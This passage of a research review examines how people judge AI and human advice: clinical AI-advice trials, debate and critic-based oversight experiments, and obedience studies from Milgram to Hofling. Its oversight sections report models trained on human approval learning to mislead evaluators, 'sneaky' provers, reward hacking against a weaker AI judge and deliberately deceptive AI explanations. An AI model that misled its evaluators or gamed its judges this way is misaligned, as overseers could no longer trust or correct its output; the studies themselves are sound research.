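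About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations included errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both received sound advice, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. Trained physicians therefore caught or avoided many of the errors, but far from all.

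The trial does not show whether, or how much, the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other recent work suggesting that AI support helps more when combined with AI-literacy training, but a larger average benefit does not necessarily mean that people reject bad advice more often.

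Training in the job itself may protect people more. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the more senior ones were much less susceptible to automation bias. With so few residents, the size of that difference is very uncertain.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested what a display could add to training. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different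 families.

The group with the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average covers both sound and wrong recommendations, so it does not show how many more errors the physicians caught or whether they rejected more good advice. It also does not separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

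The rating came from other models, so it could be low even when ChatGPT's wording was confident. This makes it more promising than a system's own score for flagging confident mistakes. However, errors that the researchers inserted on purpose may be easier for other models to spot than errors that ChatGPT makes by itself. If all four models make the same mistake, the physician sees a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

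## Experiments in which an AI argues for a wrong answer

The explanations described earlier sometimes persuaded people of wrong answers, although nobody had designed them to. The risk grows when a language model writes the reasons for its own recommendation, because the implementer's evidence then comes from the system she is supposed to check. For example, if the claims reviewer's software wrongly recommends ending payment, its explanation might mention that the patient walks along the corridor unaided but omit that the patient has trouble with stairs.

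Researchers who study how people can supervise more capable AI systems use a setup called consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer and a judge accepts or rejects it. In many consultancy experiments, the researchers make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position.

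### Training on human approval

Developers train many language models partly on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters can't tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward. Training can then raise the model's ratings without making its answers correct more often.

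Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge output from before and after training. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to choose between two answers and could read the passage and the model's argument. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced the output.

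| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after (%) | Wrong output accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The share of correct output barely changed. The evaluators did not put in less effort either, since they used the full three minutes per question with both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

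Before the training, the AI's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or used irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and the evidence the AI invented was more believable. Its wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed.

These were small models by current standards, and the reward for programs only imitated how people check code. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. An insurer that trained its software on which recommendations reviewers accept would make the same mistake as a developer who rewards approval, because the training would treat every correct override as a failure to persuade.

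### Honest and deceptive explanations

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 participants each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from "definitely false" to "definitely true", saw feedback from the language model GPT-3, and could then revise the rating. The researchers made about half of the feedback deceptive on purpose. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw a reason.

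Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones. They also increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong verdict without a reason did. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking or who trusted the AI less were not necessarily better protected. However, participants found an explanation less credible when its reason did not support its verdict. This helps people resist bad logic, but they have to check the facts to catch a false reason that would support the verdict if it were true.

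The researchers generated several explanations for each statement and kept the better ones, so the result shows the effect of deceptive explanations selected for quality. Their labels may also contain mistakes. Flight recorders are orange, but one example in the paper labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is orange as deceptive.

### A debate, step by step

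One remedy is to give the judge the case against the recommendation as well. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tried it with human judges as follows:

1. The researchers pick a question about a science-fiction story, with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters can read the story, but the judge cannot.
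2. They assign one answer to each of two copies of the same language model.
3. Both copies write an argument of up to 150 words without seeing the other's. Each produces 16 versions, and a model picks the one most likely to convince a judge.
4. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks those that match. The researchers tell the judge to trust only these.
5. In two further rounds, each copy reads the earlier arguments and attacks the other's case.
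6. The judge reads the transcript, chooses an answer and states a confidence between 5% and 95%.

Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% without any AI. Letting judges question the debaters did not improve accuracy. AI judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. People who went wrong with a single adviser had usually failed to get it to quote the passages that counted against its answer. The claims reviewer has the same problem with the missing stairs.

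The genuine quotations had to be marked, because otherwise a debater could have invented a different story. The judges also didn't know the story, which made debate look more useful than it may be for someone who can open the file herself. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on nine tasks. On all nine, the judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who had been assigned an answer. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

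In another version of the experiment, the adviser chose its own answer, as an AI system in real use would. The judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. With an opponent present, they rejected right choices slightly more often but also rejected wrong ones much more often.

### Later tests with human judges

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o acted as two debaters in 448 sessions and as a single adviser in another 448. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

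That small decline combines a large gain and a large loss. Judging by the number of sessions in each category, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the right answer, and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. About half of the judges who had been right at first gave up their answer when the adviser opposed it.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answers. Among initially correct judges with low confidence, 11.8% switched to the wrong answer after a debate, compared with 40.7% after hearing a single adviser. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves about equally often in both arrangements.

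Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a more realistic error rate and found no overall benefit. Their 192 participants each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language, with help from an older GPT model that they knew was usually right. The model's own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

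People who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone was 75% accurate. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. It also made them move less towards the model's answer in general and made their stated probabilities less accurate.

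In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger model than earlier experiments had, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. They recruited people so that roughly half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

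Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, however. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, so the final accuracy of 57.6% could be due to chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy than the single-adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

Grouping judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so a workplace could let confident decisions stand and send the rest to a colleague.

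In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one AI debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to add technical jargon, length, logical fallacies or a misleading emphasis on early information. These changes shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

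The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may be less vulnerable. There were also too few judges to establish an effect for any one technique. Only 30% of participants could tell which side was using a trick, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain this gap. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave only other reasons. A display that led judges to such evidence might help, although those who look for evidence may be more accurate anyway.

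### A separate critic

When researchers assign the sides in a debate, every recommendation draws an objection, even the sound ones, so the person carrying out the recommendation can learn only from the objection's content. A critic that is free to agree gives her more information, because the fact that it disagrees can also serve as a warning.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes such a critic, which OpenAI researchers trained to review computer code. Evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with it found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. An invented fault could lead an implementer to override a recommendation by mistake, so it helps to have a person filter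 the critic's objections.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined when a critic helps weaker AI judges decide whether a stronger model has solved programming problems or visual puzzles correctly. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judges' score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and they rejected about as many right ones as before. In the other two pairings, the critic had no effect.

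The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the objection instead of just summarising it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, which would matter to a reviewer with forty files.

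A critic can also learn to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker AI judge deciding the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. When the researchers also trained it to criticise its solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without this training. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length. Capping critiques at 150 words or fewer prevented this but left less room for a careful objection.

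### Training for reasons that people can check

Developers can also train a model to write reasons that are easy to check, in line with Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this using school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained a small model to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model to write solutions that the small model would accept, rewarding it for correct ones in a "helpful" role and wrong ones in a "sneaky" role. Finally, they trained the small model on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

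The small model became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training had used only the small model as a checker. But they became worse at judging the sneaky ones. The same training made the model better at both explaining honest reasons clearly and deceiving people, and whoever controls the model can choose which role it plays.

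A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one also trained to be clear, but its solutions were harder for people to check. The researchers call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". A hospital might accept this loss if staff caught enough additional errors. The method also requires known answers, which developers have for school mathematics but often lack for decisions about when a patient can safely go home.

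### When a second AI is independent

A second AI is useful to the extent that it objects to the recommendations the first one got wrong. Its overall accuracy says little about this. Take the reviewer's 1,000 files again, with 20 harmful recommendations, and suppose that a second AI objects to 49 of the 980 sound ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Second AI with different weaknesses | Second AI with similar weaknesses |
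|---|---|---|
| Harmful recommendations it objects to | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Sound recommendations it objects to | 49 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Overall accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Chance of harm when it objects | 25% | 7.5% |

The two systems look almost equally good, but the reviewer's threshold for refusing was 10%. At that threshold, she should refuse when the first system objects, but an objection from the second is too weak a reason to refuse unless she can check it. The second system's agreement is also weak evidence that a recommendation is safe, because it agrees with 16 of the 20 harmful ones.

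AI models are less likely to make the same mistakes when they have been trained differently. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that AI models judging debates often agreed strongly, partly because they came from the same family and had learned from the same kind of data. Carro and colleagues saw a related effect when AI judges discussed their verdicts. In groups of three copies of one model, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. When the group contained different models, these rates were 18.7% and 25.8%. In groups of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the models differed but did not help when they were copies.

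Most of the debates described here were between copies of one model. Assigning the copies opposite answers makes them argue differently, but if neither detects that a drug is dangerous, neither will mention the danger. Using a second model from another company may not solve this if both companies trained on similar data or rewarded answers that similar raters approved of. An insurer could also train both models to favour short hospital stays.

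The second AI also needs access to the underlying evidence. If it reads only the first system's summary, it can notice a contradiction but not that a physiotherapist's note was left out. Even the full file is not always enough, since a second AI reviewing the officer's target would have to rely on the same four-day-old image.

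## Experiments on obeying people and machines

An implementer who finds a flaw in a recommendation may still carry it out, because refusing can mean defying an employer or a commander. Psychologists have studied this pressure since the 1960s, at first only with human authorities. They found that people often obey an order even after seeing that it is harmful.

### Milgram's shock experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram of Yale University told volunteers that they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each volunteer played a "teacher", who was told to test a "learner" on word pairs and give him an electric shock after every mistake. The shocks were supposed to rise in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but in most versions the teacher could hear him protest. In one version he mentioned a heart problem, demanded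 to be let out at 150 volts and was screaming by 330. An experimenter urged hesitant teachers to go on, starting with "please continue" and ending with "you have no other choice, you must continue".

Psychiatrists who read the plan expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In the baseline version, 25 of 40 did. Milgram ran more than twenty versions, and Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, went back to his handwritten data sheets to confirm the results of each. These are the versions that bear most on the design of a workplace:

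| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: experimenter in the room, learner next door | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a telephone number to reach him | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5 |
| Two other teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10.0 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 | 20.0 |
| Another teacher presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
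| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |

Obedience fell by almost two thirds when the experimenter gave instructions by telephone. This is mildly encouraging, because software also gives its recommendations without anyone standing beside the implementer, though her supervisor may well be in the room.

Seeing two colleagues refuse had an even larger effect. The colleagues were actors, and after they defied the experimenter, he urged the real participant to continue. Their refusal showed that refusing was possible and suggested that something was wrong. A reviewer who works through forty files alone gets neither signal. When two colleagues instead pressed the participant to obey, the obedience rate rose only to 72.5%, a difference from the baseline that could be due to chance.

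In the version with two experimenters, one told the teacher to stop and the other told him to continue. The first part ended at 150 volts for everyone. In the second part, which could run to the end, 4 of 20 people went to 450 volts. In another version, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner asked him to go on, and all 20 teachers stopped. So people obeyed an order to stop at least as readily as an order to continue. This supports giving implementers a second superior they can call, as long as that person is free to disagree with the first.

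Obedience was highest when another teacher pressed the switch and the participant only read out the words. An analyst who prepares a target file for someone else to approve is in a similar position. Splitting a harmful action into small jobs may therefore reduce refusals even if it adds people who could refuse. When teachers chose the voltage themselves, almost none went to the maximum, so a wish to hurt the learner cannot explain obedience in the baseline experiment.

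Every order to continue in these experiments was a bad one, so the results can't show whether a change that encourages refusal also stops people from following sound orders. If colleagues' refusals led the claims reviewer to follow only 10% of both the sound and the harmful recommendations she receives, she would stop 18 of the 20 harmful ones but also reject 882 of the 980 sound ones.

### Criticisms of the experiments

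Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, so the percentages are rough. For example, the true rate for two disagreeing experimenters could be anywhere from about 8% to 42%. Milgram also invented new versions as he went along, and several differ from the baseline in more than one way. *Meta-Milgram* addresses these problems by analysing 740 participants together, of whom 43.6% went to the end. Eight of 14 features of the situation were independently associated with obedience, with explicit orders and refusing colleagues among the strongest. Contrary to common sense, obedience was higher when an ordinary participant gave the orders than when a researcher did, after adjustment for the other features. *Meta-Milgram* cautions that this finding may be unreliable.

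Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts, so some participants faced more pressure than Milgram reported. Many participants also seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. Those who suspected a trick may have pressed the switch to see what would happen, and the count of people who reached 450 volts does not distinguish them from those who believed they were hurting a man.

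*Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) goes further and argues that Milgram put together a gloomy story about human nature. It says he refined the procedure until it produced high obedience and timed the first sessions to coincide with the climax of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust. The paper objects to the selective reporting and to reading the results as a verdict on humanity, but it does not deny that situations influence people. For designing workplaces, the large variation between versions of the experiment is more useful than the 62.5% figure anyway.

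### Obeying an order or sharing a goal

Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and lose sight of what their actions do. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, reject this in favour of "engaged followership". (This is Alexander Haslam; *Meta-Milgram* is by Nick Haslam.) On their view, participants listened to both the experimenter and the learner, and what they did depended on whom they identified with. Participants who saw themselves as partners in a worthwhile piece of science went on, while those who identified with the learner as a fellow citizen stopped.

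Participants' responses to the experimenter's prompts give some support to this reading. "The experiment requires that you continue" appeals to a shared purpose, while "you have no other choice, you must continue" is a plain order. Participants nearly always refused when the experimenter gave the plain order. That order always came last, to people who had already resisted three prompts, so these refusals alone prove little. But in a later study where different groups heard different prompts, the plain order was also the least effective.

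Reicher and Haslam also had present-day observers read descriptions of Milgram's versions and estimate how strongly they would identify with the experimenter and with the learner in each. Obedience had been higher in the versions where the observers expected to identify with the experimenter. *Shock Treatment* reports a restaging in which 14 professional actors played characters who believed they had signed up for a psychology experiment. All were willing to go beyond 150 volts, nearly all refused after the plain order, and those who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. The observers were judging experiments they had not taken part in, and 14 actors playing a role are weak evidence about how people behave as themselves.

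Other explanations remain open. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) lists several proposed by other researchers, including a social norm against openly defying authority, surprise at an unexpected task, and the tendency to continue what one has started. Each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the one before, so a participant who stopped at 300 volts had to explain to himself why 285 had been acceptable. Similarly, a reviewer who refuses to end payment for a tenth patient has to explain why it was acceptable to end it for the previous nine on the same grounds.

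These theories imply different remedies. If people obey because they no longer feel responsible, a hospital should make it clear that they are. If they obey because they believe in the goal, reminding them of their responsibility may achieve little, since a reviewer who thinks that shorter stays keep insurance affordable may feel responsible for keeping it affordable. She would need to see what the decision does to the patient. Milgram's results fit this remedy. Obedience fell to 40% when the learner sat in the same room, to 30% when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate, and to 15% when the learner was a friend or relative. But sympathy can also lead people to refuse sound recommendations, for example when a patient is unhappy about going home but well enough to do so.

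### Two experiments on hospital wards

A volunteer in a laboratory can leave without risking a job. Charles Hofling and colleagues wanted to know what happens at work, and in 1966 they published an experiment on nurses who did not know they were in one. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes it in detail:

1. A researcher telephones a nurse on night duty and introduces himself as Dr Smith from the psychiatry department. She has never met him.
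2. He asks her to look in the medicine cabinet for a drug called Astroten. The researchers have invented the drug and filled the box with harmless pills. The label gives a maximum daily dose of 10 mg.
3. He tells her to give a patient 20 mg. He is in a hurry, he says, and will sign the form when he arrives in about ten minutes.
4. A hidden observer steps in when the nurse approaches the patient with the drug, starts to contact another professional, or has done neither after ten minutes.

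The call broke several rules. The hospital did not allow orders by telephone, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the limit on the box. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it. At another hospital, 33 nurses and student nurses read about the same situation, and 31 said they would refuse.

In interviews soon afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose exceeded the limit. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, so even they may not have thought the order harmful. Much of Hofling's result, which is usually presented as evidence of obedience, therefore reflects failures to notice a problem or judge it serious, which are earlier steps in a refusal.

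Fear of the consequences also played a part. The nurses said doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed when a nurse refused. When everyone breaks a rule, such as the one against telephone orders, another breach no longer serves as a warning. Milgram's experimenter had much less influence when he was absent, but Hofling's nurses obeyed a caller, so the telephone does not by itself make people refuse. Hofling's caller made a single request of a kind the nurses received all the time, whereas Milgram's experimenter needed his volunteers to keep going while a man screamed.

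Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose. Only two prepared to give it.

| | Hofling and colleagues (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurse had never met | The name of a real physician she knew |
| Drug | Astroten, which nobody had heard of | Valium, which she knew well |
| Colleagues | Nobody available to ask | Free to consult others |
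| Ready to give the overdose | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but it has at least three possible causes. Nurses who knew Valium could recognise the dose as dangerous without reading the label. Nurses who could talk to colleagues could find out whether their doubt was reasonable, and could share the blame for refusing. Knowing the physician could have made nurses more likely to obey, because a familiar name carries more authority, or less likely, because a familiar person may be easier to question. Hospitals and the position of nurses may also have changed in the eleven years between the studies.

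To separate the three causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time. Testing every combination would take eight groups. With 20 nurses in each, that is 160 nurses, four times as many as in the two studies combined. No one seems to have done this. The comparison still gives designers two plausible suggestions. An unfamiliar drug resembles a recommendation that the implementer cannot judge, so more knowledge of the subject should help her. A colleague she can reach might help even when she lacks that knowledge.

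Neither study included an unusual order that was right. Doctors sometimes have good reasons to exceed the dose on a label, and a nurse who always refused such orders would leave those patients without treatment. Consulting a colleague works better in these cases, since the colleague can also explain why the dose is justified.

More recent simulations fall between the two results. In 2020, Delaloye and colleagues had 48 hospital teams treat a simulated child in a cardiac emergency while an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug. Exactly half followed the order. Teams were more likely to obey when their members challenged each other poorly and when the actor behaved more hierarchically. The participants were professionals doing a familiar job, although no child was in danger.

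### Advice from a robot on whether to kill

Machines usually lack a physician's power to make life difficult for a nurse. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how much they influence people anyway. Participants saw eight aerial images in succession for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One of the images then reappeared without its symbol. The participant had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident she was. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could change her answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

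| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice (%) | 72.1 | 65.0 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed (%) | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| Correct after the robot disagreed (%) | 53.8 | 41.3 |

Participants did show some judgement. They were more willing to change their answer when it was wrong or they felt unsure of it, and less willing to change it from civilians to enemies. If people in the laboratory were as accurate before a disagreement as they were overall, they gave up about 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. Whether the robot looked like a person or a camera on a stand made little difference.

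Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The robot's advice was worthless, but the participants could not know that because nobody told them after each round who had been right. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who remembers an image poorly and believes that the robot saw it clearly has a good reason to change her mind. Her mistake is trusting the robot without evidence, even though it had introduced itself as fallible.

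The robot also gave no orders and told participants that the decision was theirs, so the experiment tested judgement under uncertainty. It provides little evidence about how people act when they know that a recommendation is wrong. Holbrook and colleagues add that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise.

People may resist a machine more when the question is openly moral. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of ethical decisions in the military, an AI or a human adviser argued for a course of action. Participants often questioned whether the AI understood morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. None of those with the AI adviser mentioned following it blindly. But these are people's own accounts of their reasons, which may not be reliable, since most of the nurses who only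 read about Dr Smith also expected to refuse.

### Orders from a robot

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) put a robot in the experimenter's place. For ethical reasons, they ended the procedure at the tenth switch (150 volts). Twenty people took instructions from a robot and 20 from a professor. In each group, 18 pressed all ten switches. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that those who refused did so late, at the seventh and ninth switches with the professor and at the eighth with the robot.

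These groups are too small to show that robots and professors have equal authority, since a result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. Obedience was also so high that a difference had little room to appear. An earlier partial replication from Poland, described in The Psychologist, had found 90% obedience to a human experimenter. A participant who obeys a robot in a university laboratory may really be obeying the professors who put it there, just as an employee who follows her hospital's software may be obeying the hospital.

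People obeyed robots less than humans when the task was merely dull. Researchers at the University of Manitoba asked people to rename thousands of computer files, and had either a human or a small humanoid robot urge them to continue when they wanted to stop. With the human, 86% continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% with the robot. In another experiment, military cadets searched blurred radar images for targets for about 28 minutes when a human urged them on and for 8 to 11 minutes when a robot did. Perhaps it takes more authority to keep people at a boring task than to get them through ten switches, but the studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

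### Knowledge of AI

A machine's advice sways some people more easily than others. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten planes, which were partly or wholly hidden. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", or no advice. The advice was right or wrong at random. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested.

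Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. Participants changed their answers most often when the adviser was described as a well-tested human, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they changed them more often for an AI than for a human.

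Very few participants knew much about AI. The average was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, so the top of the curve is based on a small part of the sample. The task was also hard. Even in the practice rounds, without time pressure, people identified an average of 2.65 planes out of five, hardly more than they would have by guessing, so taking advice was reasonable for most of them.

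*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Defense One (2026), a news site on military affairs, reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice from the AI and scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge. According to the paper, the cadets' trust in the AI was better calibrated rather than lower in general.

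The cadets' education may explain their results, but the paper acknowledges that it cannot prove the effect of training. West Point teaches all cadets to work with AI and had made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for that academic year. But cadets also differ from the public in how the academy selects them, in their military training and in their reasons for taking such a task seriously. Members of the public had also done the experiment earlier, when fewer people had used AI. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been the more interested ones. In addition, no cadet had a commander who wanted the target approved.

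### Who disobeys

Most of these experiments rely on pretended harm, but the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar uses real, mildly painful electric shocks. In Caspar (2021), *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, volunteers come in pairs and take turns as "agent" and "victim". The experimenter orders the agent to shock the victim, sometimes for a small payment. The experiment needs no cover story, and every agent knows or will soon know how the shock feels.

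Earlier experiments of this kind found that people who act under orders have a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Researchers often measure it by asking people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone, because the interval tends to seem shorter to people who chose to press. Under orders, participants also felt less responsible and responded less to the victim's pain. This gives some support to Milgram's idea that authority changes how people experience their own actions, but it does not show that the change makes them obey, since they may obey for other reasons and feel less responsible as a result.

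Of about 800 volunteers in such experiments, 27 disobeyed, and 21 of those, less than 3% of all volunteers, did so to spare the other person. A far larger share of Milgram's participants stopped before the end. The shocks were mild, though, and the victim had agreed to them and would get a turn as agent, so many participants may have seen no reason to refuse. Caspar designed the new procedure partly because researchers cannot study disobedience if almost nobody disobeys.

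A related study, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, examined people who pass on orders, as many implementers do. Its 40 participants relayed orders from the experimenter to another person, who pressed the button. They passed on an average of 24.6 of the 30 orders to give a shock, or 82%. When they could decide freely, they asked for a shock in 41% of 60 rounds. Their free choices were almost the same whether a person or a robot carried them out.

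Nurses who refuse a physician's order may differ from their colleagues mainly in feeling personally responsible. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass that found this difference. It fits with the weaker sense of agency people have under orders, but the nurses were recalling past events, and those who had refused may have remembered feeling responsible even if they hadn't at the time.

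Disobedience is not always a sign of conscience. In the study of intermediaries, 12 of the 40 participants said they had deliberately disobeyed at times. Ten of them held back shocks the experimenter had ordered. The other two disobeyed orders to give a shock and orders not to give one equally often, so they hurt people they had been told not to shock.

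## Records of real overrides in hospitals, courts, child protection and software

Workplace records can cover years of decisions by people doing their own jobs, while experiments on advice and obedience put people in invented situations, usually for an hour or two. Researchers can also use some workplace records to estimate whether the overrides were right.

### How software records an override

Most override records are a by-product of the software that makes the recommendations. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes one such program, used at 36 primary care practices linked to two Boston hospitals. When a physician prescribed a drug that interacted with one the patient already took, the program showed a warning. If the combination was life-threatening, she had to stop the other drug before she could prescribe the new one. If it was likely to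 cause serious injury, she could cancel the order or override the warning.

To override the warning, she had to pick a reason from a menu. She could promise to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, state that the patient had already tolerated the combination or that there was no reasonable alternative, or choose "other" and type an explanation. The record therefore contains what she entered to get past the warning, which may not match her real reason or what she did next.

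Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and judged 338 appropriate. They then checked these 338 against the patients' charts.

| Reason in the record | Overrides checked | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|
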